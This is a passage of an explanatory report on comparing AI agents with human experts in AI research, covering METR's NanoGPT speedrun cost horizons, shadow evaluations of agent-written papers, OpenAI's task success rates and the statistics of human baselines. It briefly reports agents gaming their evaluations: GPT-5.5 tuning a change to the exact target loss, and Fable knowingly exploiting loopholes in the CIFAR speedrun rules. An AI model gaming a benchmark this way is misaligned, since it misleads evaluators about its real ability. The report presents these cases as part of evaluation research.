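The 95% interval for the correction is 1.07 to 2.62, so from that uncertainty alone, a 1% speed-up could cost from about $1,600 to $3,900. Hours per 1% vary far more between individual records. One record took 5 hours and gained 1.3%, and another took 16 hours and gained 0.3%, a 14-fold difference.

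METR thinks its estimate is probably too low because it leaves out the research papers that contributors drew on and the time they spent just thinking. One of the two contributors interviewed put that thinking time at about 500 hours over the year. That adds about 28 hours to each of the person's 18 records, more than the average of 24 hours per record reported in the interviews. The estimate also leaves out contributors' computing costs, but this matters much less, since the same person paid about $3,000 for all 18 records.

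The fixed price is also only approximate, and it applies only over a limited range of records. Before record 19, when contestants were mostly adopting known methods, a 1% speed-up cost about $200. Since then the average has stayed close to $2,500, although improvements should get harder to find as the program gets faster. Calendar time would have been a poor substitute for hours of work, because the record stood near three minutes for the first half of 2025 and then fell by 20% in three months, according to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*.

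METR argues that comparisons between models survive an error in the human price. If the price is wrong by a fixed factor, every horizon moves in the same direction, and the models keep their order as long as their curves have similar shapes. METR's own check supports this only in part:

| Assumed human cost of 1% | $1,000 | $2,500 | $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon of Claude Opus 4.8 | $120 | $3,300 | $14,400 |
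| Horizon of GPT-5.5 | $160 | $2,300 | $9,400 |

GPT-5.5 is slightly ahead at the lowest price and clearly behind at the other two. The order of two similar models, like the horizons themselves, thus depends on a price that METR knows only roughly. METR expects the speed-up at the crossing point to be more stable than the horizon. For Opus 4.8, that speed-up is about 1.3% at the middle price and 1.4% at the highest, but only 0.12% at the lowest.

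### Six agent runs

METR started six models from record 78, which contestants set in March 2026 with a time of 85.56 seconds. Each agent could spend up to $10,000 over five days and had 32 GPUs for parallel experiments. In most runs, the experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost. An agent could therefore spend $7,000 or more on GPUs in one run, over twice what the contributor with 18 records had paid to set all 18.

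METR attributes much of this waste to its own software, which gave the agents constant access to all the GPUs. But METR doesn't expect cheaper experiments to change the horizons dramatically, because the agents' curves are nearly flat by the time they meet the human line.

After the runs, METR repeated every solution that claimed progress more than 40 times. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had seemed to improve on the record, but their gains disappeared, which left them with horizons of $0. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. These are the results for the strongest two:

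| | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Main changes added up, as measured during the run | about 2% | about 1.6% |
| Speed-up on revalidation | about 1.5% | about 1% |
| Part that the contest's maintainer would accept | about 0.9% | about 0.5% |

The maintainer liked some of the ideas and called GPT-5.5's rewrite of the code that loads the training text the "coolest one". But he rejected changes that worked only for this exact target, such as GPT-5.5's change that stopped updating part of the network once the loss was within about 0.001 of 3.28. Most of the other changes were "fiddling with knobs", which he would accept but considered less useful for training other models. If only the changes he would accept counted, the horizons would be at most about $2,250 for Opus 4.8 and $1,250 for GPT-5.5, because people could deliver the same speed-ups for that much.

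At the wage METR uses, $3,300 buys 22 hours of a contributor's time. METR estimates that people have put about 1,650 hours into the contest, worth roughly $250,000. It concludes that agents working alone have had little effect on the contest's progress.

### How noise inflates the best score

Training time and final loss vary a little between runs of the same program. An agent that tries hundreds of versions and keeps the one with the best measurement will often keep a lucky one. If the noise is normally distributed, the best of 100 measurements is on average 2.5 standard deviations better than the mean, just as the best of 100 experts is.

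If the measured speed has a standard deviation of 0.5% and an agent tries 100 changes that have no effect, the best of them will seem to make the program about 1.25% faster, nearly as much as Opus 4.8 really gained. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 versions, so it had many chances to get a fast measurement by luck.

Measuring each version several times reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. With eight measurements per version, the standard deviation of the average falls to 0.5% / √8, or 0.18%, and the best of the 100 useless changes still looks 0.44% faster. Removing the bias requires measuring the chosen version again and ignoring the measurements used to choose it. In this example, 40 new measurements would show an average improvement of zero, give or take 0.08%. METR still reports the best of its revalidated scores, which brings back a little of the bias.

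### Why the early lead runs out

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an agent to a robot that picks apples quickly but reaches only the lower branches. People pick more slowly and can reach the whole tree. If the robot can reach a share λ of the apples, then:

apples left = λ × e^(−r_H x_H − r_A x_A) + (1 − λ) × e^(−r_H x_H)

Here x_H and x_A are the amounts spent on people and on the agent, and r_H and r_A are the rates at which each finds apples per dollar. If only the agent works, x_H is zero, and a share 1 − λ of the apples stays on the tree however much is spent on the agent. The agent's curve in the two-percent example has this shape, which resembles the results on PaperBench and RE-Bench, where people overtook the agents with more time.

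The model shows why an employer can't keep making large gains by running a cheap agent again and again. In the example, the first $5,000 brings a speed-up of 1.99%, and the next $5,000 adds only 0.01 percentage points because hardly any low apples are left. A new AI model that could reach higher apples would bring another burst of quick improvements. The example simplifies real research. For instance, it leaves out the way people's discoveries can open up new work for agents.

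An agent's horizon therefore depends on whether other agents have already worked on the program. Record 78 included some agent-made improvements, which probably shortened the horizons. Starting from an older record avoids this, but agents can then reuse later records they recall from training. When METR started agents from a November 2024 record, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote that it would "apply known speedrun improvements" and did so. METR excluded those runs from its results. It found no sign that any model could recall the records after number 78.

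The measure also requires the agent's returns to diminish faster than people's. If an agent gained 1% for every $1,000, however much it spent, it would never fall behind people who charge $2,500 for the same gain, so the curves would never cross. METR would then compare the two prices directly. METR adds that if this happened across all of frontier AI research, AI research would count as automated under many definitions.

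### Cheap agents with short horizons

An expenditure horizon of $3,300 may seem hard to reconcile with the low cost of most successful runs in METR's time-horizon study. *Expenditure on Agents* (Cunningham, 2026) makes the more general claim that, broadly, agents either do a task more cheaply than people or can't do it at all, with few tasks in between.

Both findings can be true because the tasks behind the cost figures have a fixed pass mark. The agent in the example needs $693 to reach a speed-up of 1%, and people need $2,500. If the pass mark were 1%, the agent would cost 28% as much as people. If it were 3%, the same agent would fail on any budget, and its spending wouldn't appear in the average cost of successful runs. A low cost per success helps people whose tasks agents can finish, but it doesn't show how much an agent can improve its result on an open-ended problem.

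Someone who can hire both should switch from the agent to people once the next dollar would buy as much improvement from people as from the agent. This happens before the horizon, where the last dollars spent on the agent bring almost no improvement. In the example, the switch comes at $1,609, after a speed-up of 1.6%. People would have charged $4,000 for the same result, so the agent saves about $2,390. METR calls this the cost saving and thinks it reflects an agent's economic value somewhat better than the horizon does, but is harder to estimate.

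With $10,000, the agent alone would reach a 2% improvement and people alone 4%. Spending $1,609 on the agent and the rest on people would reach almost 5%, if people still make as much progress per dollar after the agent has finished. Comparing the two separately can therefore show that people do better but miss that the best way to spend the money may be to use both.

People could also work with an agent throughout, for example by choosing which of its ideas to pursue. METR draws a hypothetical curve on which such teams beat both people alone and agents alone at every budget, but it has no data on teams in the speedrun. It also cites an earlier study in which people did worse with AI help than without it. Randomly assigning contributors to work with or without an agent would show whether teams do better, but METR says such an experiment would be difficult to organize.

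### Newer runs without dollar figures

Prime Intellect, a company that trains AI models and builds tools for automated research, has run agents on a different track of the speedrun. Contestants on this track try to reach the target loss in the fewest training steps, regardless of time. They may change little besides the optimizer (the method for updating the model's parameters).

Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two weeks of work in spring by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Opus reached 2,930 steps, beating the human record of 2,990. But the agents built on methods people were publishing at the time, and staff intervened about 100 times. When the agents had to come up with new ideas, they couldn't improve on the baseline. They also used about 14,000 GPU-hours, which would cost $28,000 even at an assumed $2 per hour, not counting tokens.

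For Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, published in August, the company made 153 runs with 18 models and no internet access. The agents started at 3,290 steps, and the human record was 2,600. The results include:

| Model | Fewest steps | Share of the gap closed | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2,726 | 82% | 8.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2,920 | 54% | 2.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,018 | 39% | 3.0 |
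| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,042 | 36% | 6.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 8% | 1.1 |

Fable 5 and Opus 5 did much better than the two models that had led METR's test, so their expenditure horizons are probably longer too. We don't know how much longer, because Prime Intellect gives no dollar costs and METR's dollar figure for human improvements applies to training time, not steps. Fable 5's returns diminished, as it saved 280 steps on the first day and 284 over the following week or so.

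The starting point also makes these results easier to achieve than METR's. The agents began well behind the human record, so they could catch up by using methods similar to published ones, and none invented a fundamentally new method. METR's agents began close to the best that people had achieved.

Small differences in the table are weak evidence that one model is better than another. Prime Intellect usually started at least three runs per model and continued the most promising one after about a day. At that point, two runs of the same model were typically 54 steps apart, more than twice the final gap between Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol. To guard against lucky records, the company accepted a claim only if the average of eight training runs beat the target by a margin that luck alone would produce about once in a thousand tries. Even so, 100 independent claims with no real improvement would have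 about a 10% chance of producing at least one false record.

*Prime Agent* (Karten, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested on the same track whether the software around the model matters. It compared Prime Intellect's own agent software with an alternative, using three models, and the final records differed little relative to the noise. Most of the researchers work for Prime Intellect, which would have benefited from a large difference, and this makes the finding more credible. The result also fits METR's view that better software would save its agents money without helping them make much more progress.

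Fable also improved on the record in a similar contest, to train an image classifier on the CIFAR-10 dataset. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* reports that it cut the time from 1.98 to 1.828 seconds, while Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 couldn't improve on the record. But Fable had exploited loopholes in the rules, sometimes knowingly, and people had to regrade much of its work to separate the real speed-up from the rest. The agent's budget should include the cost of that checking.

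## Open-ended research judged by the original authors

Much research has no clear score like program speed in the NanoGPT speedrun, and two good papers on the same question can use different methods and reach different findings. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on this kind of work in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave the agents the main questions of two unpublished papers and asked those papers' authors to review the results. The reviewers rejected both of the agents' papers. Their reviews are good evidence of how the agents failed, but not of how far the agents were behind people, because nobody scored the human papers.

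### Two questions, six days and $3,000

The authors had submitted both papers to NeurIPS 2026, one of the largest machine learning conferences. One paper is about whether researchers can measure and control a language model's personality by changing its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The other is about models such as TabPFN, which make predictions from tables of data. The task is to build a detector that raises an alarm when such a model becomes less accurate on new data, before anyone knows the correct answers.

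Kirgis and colleagues call their method a shadow evaluation. The original authors wrote the questions without hinting at promising approaches and helped set the budgets. Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, agent software that works with models from different companies. It had five days, $3,000 for its own use of the model, GPU credits for experiments and full internet access, and could get feedback on its drafts from several AI reviewers.

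The researchers fixed a bug in OpenClaw that kept crashing the agents' sessions, gave the agents a sixth day, and asked them to rewrite their papers because the drafts were close to unreadable. These interventions can't explain the rejections, because all three helped the agents.

Apart from the bug, the agents did all the engineering without help. They read the literature, repaired crashing GPU machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced finished papers. The agents did better than most of the study's collaborators had predicted. In a survey before the experiment, nine of 11 expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors, and the median estimate of the chance that the authors would accept a paper was 30%.

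### Why the reviewers rejected both papers

The lead author of each original paper filled in a standard conference review:

| | Personality paper | TabPFN paper |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (1 to 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (1 to 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (1 to 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (1 to 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (1 to 6) | 2, reject | 1, strong reject |
| Reviewer's confidence (1 to 5) | 4 | 5 |

The TabPFN agent tried six approaches and discarded all of them within 14 hours, with more than 100 hours left. It then wrote a paper arguing that no detector based on the model's internal workings could work. Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto, who reviewed the paper, called this argument a "proof by example" fallacy, since a few failed attempts can't rule out all others. He agreed that the signals the agent had tried don't work. The agent also proposed a simpler detector that looks only at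 the model's predictions, but Nguyen considered it a copy of earlier work. This detector's score fell from 0.76 on artificial data to 0.60 on real data, where guessing would score 0.5.

The other agent changed a model's weights to make it more formal, cheerful, verbose, cautious or technical. It checked the result mostly by counting words from a list for each trait. David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute objected that this might be circular, because a model trained on cheerful text will use cheerful words. The agent had also run a fair test of its method against an existing one, and the result overturned its main claim. Africa therefore saw little use for the method. He was more interested in a side result, that a model can pick up the style of a misbehaving model without starting to misbehave.

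Both papers also ran over the nine-page limit, which would have been enough for NeurIPS to reject them without review.

According to *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, the research team spent more than a hundred hours on the agents' logs and found that the agents settled on an approach too early and never started over. The personality agent had planned at least 36 hours of exploration but stopped after five. The agents' AI reviewers raised many of the objections that Nguyen and Africa later made, and the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Both agents finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent, so a larger budget probably wouldn't have saved either paper.

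Opus 4.8 came close to the best expert on TasteVal, where it could see its score. On the open-ended research tasks, it had to decide for itself what would count as a good answer. The two evaluations used different tasks and experts, so this isn't a controlled comparison.

### GPT-5.6 Sol on the TabPFN question

To check whether OpenClaw was the cause, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own agent software. This agent had the same time and budget, but it spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses. When it began to test one on a larger scale, it had only a few hundred dollars left for writing the paper.

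The agent found and used a real dataset, while the first agent had relied almost entirely on artificial changes to the data. But its experiments were again too small to support firm conclusions, and it reported a negative result with no new contribution. Kirgis and colleagues give no expert scores for this paper, so the judgment that it failed in the same way is largely their own.

The second run makes a fault in OpenClaw a less likely explanation, but it doesn't show whether newer models would fail too. On TasteVal, the compute multiplier of Claude Opus 5.5 is almost three times that of Opus 4.8. The researchers plan to test stronger models on more papers. Until then, two questions and two models are too little evidence for the claim in their essay's title.

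### Reviewers with a paper of their own

A shadow evaluation avoids several problems with the usual ways of judging AI-written research. Because the original papers were unpublished, the agents couldn't have memorized the findings or found them online. The judges had also spent months on the same question, while conference reviewers often know less about a paper's subject and have only a few hours to review it. When NeurIPS sent the same submissions to two committees, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

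Kirgis and colleagues also report the failures. A developer who submits many AI-written papers for blind review can announce only the one that a conference accepts, which amounts to reporting best-of-k without giving k. Readers can check both expert reviews, as well as the agent's paper and logs for the personality question. The researchers withheld the agent's paper and logs for the TabPFN question because the human paper wasn't public yet.

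But the reviewers knew that an AI agent had written the papers. They had also written a rival paper on the same question, and they are co-authors of the study. In a side comment that he said he wouldn't put in a real review, Africa said the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper". The agent had never seen that paper and had only been asked to answer the question. The study's core team includes another author of the human TabPFN paper, and some of its members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into runaway superintelligence. The team discloses these views.

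Bias is unlikely to explain both rejections. A reviewer without a rival paper could also see that six failed attempts don't prove a general rule, and the AI reviewers, which had no rival paper, made similar criticisms. Kirgis and colleagues point out that these AI reviewers might reject every paper. They could easily check this by giving the same reviewers the two human papers.

The human papers also never went through the review that the agents' papers did, and a committee might have rejected those submissions too. Their authors took months and used far more GPU time, so we can't tell from the study whether people would have done better in six days.

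The choice of questions also favours people, because each question came from a project that had gone well enough to produce a submission. Researchers who tried something similar and gave up don't appear in the study, much as METR leaves failed attempts out of its task lengths. The agents had to hand in a paper however their research went.

The agents' two overall scores average 1.5 out of 6, but there is no human score to compare this with. Two papers are also a very small sample. An agent that wrote acceptable papers half the time would still fail both times in a quarter of such studies.

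### OpenAI's success rates on its own research tasks

OpenAI has far more cases to count because its researchers give agents work every day. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reported that agents working on their own had completed 46% of tasks estimated to take a person two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March. On four-to-eight-hour tasks, the success rate rose from 13% to 35%.

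An earlier report with the same main title, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), describes how the company judged success up to July. An AI classifier labeled tasks as successes or failures when it could determine the outcome, and OpenAI left out the uncertain cases. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention. The November figures count only tasks completed without intervention and use an updated method, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The two sets of figures therefore don't form a single trend.

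Leaving out uncertain cases can skew the reported success rate. Suppose agents clearly succeed on 40 of 100 tasks and clearly fail on 47, and the other 13 are uncertain. The reported rate is 40/87, or 46%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 53%. An AI classifier may also miss errors that a researcher notices later. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* mentions that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

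The rates also differ greatly between kinds of work. These are OpenAI's figures for August to October, two of them as given in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on a Russian technology site:

| Task | Completed without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
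| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing the code that runs finished models | 25% |

OpenAI warns that its researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, and that this alone could change the average. If monitoring made up a fifth of the work and code for finished models made up the rest, the average would be 36%. If the two were equally common, the average would be 52%, even if the agents were no better at either. Researchers may also have given agents harder work as the models improved, and if so, the figures understate the progress.

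Nobody knows how often people succeed at these tasks. METR's baseliners succeed at an estimated 38% of four-hour tasks and 29% of eight-hour tasks. If OpenAI's researchers did no better than that on their own tasks, agents with a 35% success rate would be about level with them, but if the researchers succeeded 90% of the time, the agents would be far behind.

The researchers probably do much better than METR's baseliners because they know their own code, but they wouldn't reach 100%. Naam adjusts OpenAI's figures upwards because some requests may have been ambiguous or impossible and some of the agents' tools may have failed. After this adjustment, he estimates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes. The adjustment is reasonable, since a person would also fail at an impossible request, but its size is a guess. OpenAI could measure it by having researchers do a random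 sample of the tasks they would otherwise delegate and judging their work by the same rules.

OpenAI's staff also described who came up with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. The Russian article reports that researchers in safety and in post-training (the later stages of training) credited people with all the main ideas. Some who worked on the initial training said they had developed ideas together with Codex, and one said an agent had suggested important ideas. This fits the failures in the shadow evaluations, where the agents showed poor judgment despite good engineering. But the staff were judging their own contribution, so, like the reviewers in the shadow evaluations, they had a stake in the answer.

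### How to compare agents and people on the same questions

A fair comparison would need human and agent papers on the same questions, and judges who don't know which is which. For example, researchers could choose ten questions that nobody has worked on and give each one to three human teams and three agents, all with the same deadline. A team or agent that gave up would be ranked last instead of being excluded. Specialists with no paper of their own on the question would then rank the six entries.

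Hiding who wrote each paper would take some effort, because judges can often recognise a model's style, as GDPval's graders did in blind pairwise grading. An editor could rewrite all the papers in plain language and the same format. The judges could also guess who wrote each one, to check whether the blinding had worked.

Each question would yield nine pairs of one human paper and one agent paper, from which to calculate the agents' win rate. Using three human teams per question would avoid the limits of relying on a single professional per task, as GDPval does, but the number of questions matters more for precision. If the agents' win rate typically varies by 30 percentage points from one question to another, the average across ten questions would have a 95% margin of error of about 19 points. Forty questions would halve that margin.

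The human papers would cost about $170,000 for 30 teams if each team were one researcher working six eight-hour days at $119 an hour, the rate used to calculate TasteVal's costs. Three months of work per team would cost about ten times as much. Six days might be too short for people to show their strengths, since they overtook o1 on PaperBench only after a day of work. Collecting a draft from everyone after six days and another after three months would show whether the winner depends on the time limit.

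Researchers could start with papers that already exist, which would take fewer resources. Kirgis and colleagues mention a similar project in the natural sciences, in which outside experts compare AI-written papers with published originals. These experts have no paper of their own to defend, but the agents may have already seen the originals, which are public.

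## What the cases have in common, and what a sound claim needs

No two of these comparisons used the same kind of experts, the same budget and the same scoring, so their results can't be placed on a single scale. The number in brackets is how many tasks each comparison with people covers.

| Case | People | Statistic for the people | Budget | Scoring | What the result supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
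| METR's time horizon (228) | Contractors new to each project | Geometric mean time of successful attempts | At most eight paid hours per task for people, a token and time limit for agents | Pass or fail | Agents are improving quickly on tidy software tasks |
| PaperBench (3) | Machine-learning PhDs and PhD students | Best of three attempts | 48 hours for people, up to 36 for o1 | Rubric with partial credit | The best of three people overtook o1 after about a day |
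| Anthropic's hiring test (1) | Job applicants | Best score | Two hours, with extra computing for the agent | Clock cycles | Claude Opus 4.5 beat every applicant at one short optimization problem |
| GDPval (220) | Professionals with strong careers | One deliverable per task | No common limit | Blind preference | Graders mostly liked GPT-5.5's work at least as much, on fully specified tasks |
| Mercor's study (4) | Twelve licensed accountants | Mean | Mostly 30 to 180 minutes for people, under ten for the agent | Strict rubric | Claude Opus 5 beat all twelve on simplified tasks |
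| ARTEMIS (1) | Ten penetration testers | Rank | Ten hours | Points for difficulty and severity | One run beat nine of the ten on one network |
| AgentDS (17) | 29 teams in an open contest | Rank | Ten days for teams, ten minutes per challenge for agents | Rank converted to a score | Claude Code placed 10th in a field where many teams skipped challenges |
| TasteVal (8) | 24 experienced AI researchers | Best of two or more | 40 GPU-hours | Computing needed to match a score | Claude Opus 5.5 used experiments more efficiently than the best of a few experts |
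| NanoGPT speedrun (1) | Contest contributors | Average cost of a 1% speed-up | Equal dollars | Training time | The best agent was the better buy only on small budgets |
| Shadow evaluations (2) | Authors of the original papers | None | Six days and $3,000 for agents, months for people | Conference review | The agents' papers weren't good enough to publish |

### Patterns across the ten comparisons

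Only Mercor compared an agent's mean score with the experts' mean, which is what "better than experts on average" literally means. PaperBench, the hiring test and TasteVal compare agents with the best person. GDPval has one professional per task, so its win rate estimates how often a model would beat a randomly drawn professional of the calibre OpenAI selected. Anyone who cites these other four results as proof that agents beat the average expert is claiming something the researchers didn't measure, although TasteVal's standard is harder to meet than the average.

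The most open-ended work has some of the smallest samples. Kirgis and colleagues could study only two papers because a specialist needs days to judge each one, whereas GDPval's graders took about an hour per comparison and covered 220 tasks. Three of the ten comparisons use a single task. Running ARTEMIS again on the same network, or hiring ten more testers, would make the result for that network more certain but wouldn't show how the agent would do on a different one.

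Agents tend to do well when they can see a score or have a detailed request, and badly when they have to decide for themselves what counts as a good answer. METR also found that agents' results dropped substantially when it judged their work as a whole instead of with an algorithm. The models in the table are nearly two years apart, which could explain some of the contrast, but Claude Opus 4.8 appears in three of the cases. It was competitive on TasteVal and, with small budgets, on the speedrun, but failed in both shadow evaluations. This suggests that the type of task matters, though the three cases include only 11 tasks in total.

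In most of these comparisons, the agent also cost much less than the people. Jaffe and Sherburn suggest that agents could do significantly better on TasteVal if researchers spent as much on them as on experts. They tested extra spending by making Opus 5.0 think for longer between experiments, which raised its total cost by 53% and its measured efficiency by 38%. But the 95% interval for the efficiency ratio runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so efficiency may not have improved.

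In its study of the speedrun, METR (2026) found that the newer agents kept improving by roughly the same amount each time their budget doubled. An agent that costs a thirtieth as much as an expert could double its spending about five times before the costs were equal. Those doublings could bring a large lead or a small one, depending on the task, so a low price isn't evidence that the agent would be far ahead at equal cost.

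None of the benchmarks is a random sample of anyone's job. In a January note on the limits of its time horizons, METR (2026) explains that benchmark developers mostly build tasks that models can't do yet but might manage in one or two years. An agent could therefore trail experts on the benchmark and still beat them at the easier tasks that fill most of their week. The benchmarks are also biased in the agents' favor, because AI companies can train their models on any kind of task a program can grade, so agents may do better on such tasks than on the rest of the job.

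### How precisely a study can measure the average difference

Suppose a study has T tasks. On each task, m experts make one attempt each, the agent makes k runs, and every attempt gets a normalized score. The researcher subtracts the experts' mean from the agent's mean on each task, then averages the T differences.

A repeat of the study would give a somewhat different average. The new tasks might suit the agent better or worse, the new experts might be stronger or weaker, and the new runs might be luckier. Let σ_task be the standard deviation of the true gap between agent and experts from one task to another, σ_expert the standard deviation between experts on the same task, and σ_run the standard deviation between runs on the same task. Then:

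variance of the average difference ≈ σ_task² / T + σ_expert² / (T × m) + σ_run² / (T × k)

The square root of this variance is the standard error, the typical distance between the study's average and the one that an unlimited study would find. In this invented example, the standard deviations are 0.3 for tasks, 0.35 for experts and 0.2 for runs:

| Design | Variance from tasks | Variance from experts | Variance from runs | Standard error |
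|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 tasks, 2 experts and 6 runs per task | 0.0113 | 0.0077 | 0.0008 | 0.14 |
| Twice as many runs | 0.0113 | 0.0077 | 0.0004 | 0.14 |
| Twice as many experts | 0.0113 | 0.0038 | 0.0008 | 0.13 |
| Twice as many tasks | 0.0056 | 0.0038 | 0.0004 | 0.10 |

More runs hardly improve the estimate, although they are the easiest thing to add. Even with unlimited experts and unlimited runs on the same eight tasks, the standard error would be 0.3 / √8, or about 0.11. Adding eight new tasks would therefore improve the estimate more than any number of extra runs on the existing ones.

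TasteVal has a similar design, and Jaffe and Sherburn report that the choice of tasks dominates their uncertainty.

With so few tasks, a 95% interval extends about 2.36 standard errors in each direction rather than the usual 1.96, because eight differences give only a rough estimate of how much such differences vary. In the example, the interval is ±0.33, so an agent that led by 0.2 on these eight tasks might well be behind on other tasks of the same kind. Narrowing the interval to ±0.1 would take more than 60 tasks.

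Claims about reliability need even more evidence. METR estimates in its January note that measuring a time horizon at 99% success would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths. Far fewer than 1% of those tasks would have to be faulty, or even a perfect agent might appear to fail too often.

After the study, a researcher can calculate the standard error without knowing the three standard deviations. The eight differences already include the variation from tasks, experts and runs, so the standard error is their standard deviation divided by √8. Readers can do the same if the researcher publishes the result for each task. The longer formula is useful for planning a study because it shows where more money would help.

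If the researcher compares the agent with the better of two experts instead of their mean, the standard error in the example rises from 0.14 to 0.15. The best score in a small group depends more on who is in it than the average does.

All of this assumes that the tasks are a random sample of the work in question, that each expert attempts only one task, and that the attempts are independent. Real studies often don't meet these conditions. Five variants of the same programming problem, for example, provide little more information than one. Experts who trained in the same group may share blind spots, in which case ten of them provide less information than ten independent experts.

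Comparing two agents with each other is easier than comparing either one with people. Both agents attempt the same tasks, and if the experts were unusually weak, both look better than they should. Jaffe and Sherburn are therefore more confident in the trend across models than in any single model's multiplier. METR takes a similar view of time horizons. A benchmark can be good evidence that agents have improved a great deal even if it is poor evidence that they have passed the experts.

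### When the same experts attempt several tasks

Recruiting a new expert for every attempt is a lot of work, so researchers often ask each person to do several tasks. The attempts are then not independent, because a strong expert raises the human score on every task they do.

Suppose half of the expert variance in the example comes from general ability, which people take with them from task to task, and the other half is specific to each task. If n people each attempt all T tasks, the variance becomes:

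variance ≈ σ_task² / T + σ_general² / n + σ_specific² / (T × n) + σ_run² / (T × k)

The term for general ability doesn't contain T, so adding tasks can't reduce it. Only more people can. With six runs per task, as before:

| Design | Human attempts | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 16 people, each doing one of 8 tasks | 16 | 0.14 |
| 2 people, each doing all 8 tasks | 16 | 0.22 |
| 2 people, each doing all 16 tasks | 32 | 0.20 |
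| 4 people, each doing all 8 tasks | 32 | 0.17 |

Sixteen attempts by two people are a much weaker baseline than one attempt each by 16 people, but the phrase "16 human attempts" on its own could describe either.

Radiologists have long dealt with this problem in multi-reader, multi-case studies, where several radiologists (the readers) each interpret the same set of scans (the cases). Hospitals want to know whether the result will hold for other doctors and other patients, so the analysis treats both readers and cases as samples from larger groups, and a large number of scans can't make up for having only two readers.

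Researchers mostly use these studies to compare two ways of reading scans, for example with and without help from software. Each radiologist reads the same scans both ways, often weeks apart so that they don't remember the scans. The radiologist's general ability affects both readings, so it largely cancels out. It doesn't cancel out when researchers compare people with an agent, because it affects only the people's results.

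The statistical treatment does carry over. A bootstrap for such a study would resample people as well as tasks, keeping each person's attempts together. With the invented numbers above and five runs per task, a study in which twelve people each did four tasks would have a standard error of 0.18. Nearly three quarters of the variance would come from the choice of tasks, so a researcher studying accounting in general would learn more from adding new tasks than from adding new accountants.

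### A review of 115 human baselines

In *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) examined 115 human baselines using criteria from measurement theory and from the ways psychologists, economists and political scientists compare groups of people. From these criteria they wrote recommendations for designing, carrying out and reporting a human baseline, which they condensed into a checklist for researchers.

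They conclude that most of the comparisons "aren't very trustworthy". Their plain-language summary gives two examples of what goes wrong. Many studies have too few people, and many give people and AI systems tasks that seem the same but differ in practice.

The review appeared in July 2025, before eight of the ten cases in the table. The newer studies still have differences of the second kind. AgentDS gave teams far more time than agents, and GDPval's professionals had written their own assignments. These differences favour people, so correcting them might make the agents look better.

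The number of people a study needs depends on how it uses them. GDPval has only one professional per task, but its 220 tasks are enough to estimate an average difference quite precisely. In the example, 220 tasks with one expert each would give a standard error of about 0.03. One professional per task is too few only for showing where a model ranks within a profession.

*Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, a tutorial on basic statistics, makes the broader complaint that many evaluations of language models lack the statistical rigour to support their conclusions, which leads to overconfidence in results that might not replicate.

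### The cost of human baselines

One objection is that rigorous human baselines for tasks lasting several days cost too much. TasteVal's 24 human attempts cost an average of $9,123 each, or about $219,000 in total. METR calls building its tasks and timing people on them "super expensive", and it spent several researcher-years on a set of human times that is still incomplete. By contrast, the roughly 1,000 agent runs it needs for a new model would take about a day if nothing broke, though in practice the whole process takes one or two weeks.

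In the example, an interval of ±0.1 would require more than 60 tasks. With two experts per task at TasteVal's prices, the human attempts alone would cost over $1.1 million. A large AI company could afford that, but few university groups could.

Reusing a baseline lowers its cost per model. Jaffe and Sherburn compared 20 models with the same 24 human attempts, so the baseline cost about $11,000 per model, slightly less than they spent running Opus 5.5. A good baseline also remains useful for new models, provided the tasks stay secret. But any mistake in it affects every comparison that uses it.

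Researchers can also choose a more efficient design, though the gains are modest. TasteVal's tasks took about 30 hours each to design. If design time costs the same per hour as an expert's time, eight tasks with two experts and six runs per task cost about $188,000. Fourteen tasks with one expert and two runs per task cost slightly less and reduce the standard error in the example from 0.14 to 0.13. But with only one expert per task, researchers can't measure how much experts differ on the same task.

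Human baselines are expensive, which is a good reason to use small samples but not to report them vaguely or draw sweeping conclusions. Wei and colleagues ask for transparency as well as rigour, and it takes hours rather than months to describe how the participants were found and paid and to publish each of their scores. A study with three experts is sound if it claims only that the agent beat those three.

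The objection is strongest for projects that last a month or more. A single 160-hour attempt would cost about $19,000 at TasteVal's hourly rate. People also usually need colleagues for projects that take months, so a contractor working alone would be a poor substitute for the usual team, however much the researcher paid.

### Alternatives to average human scores

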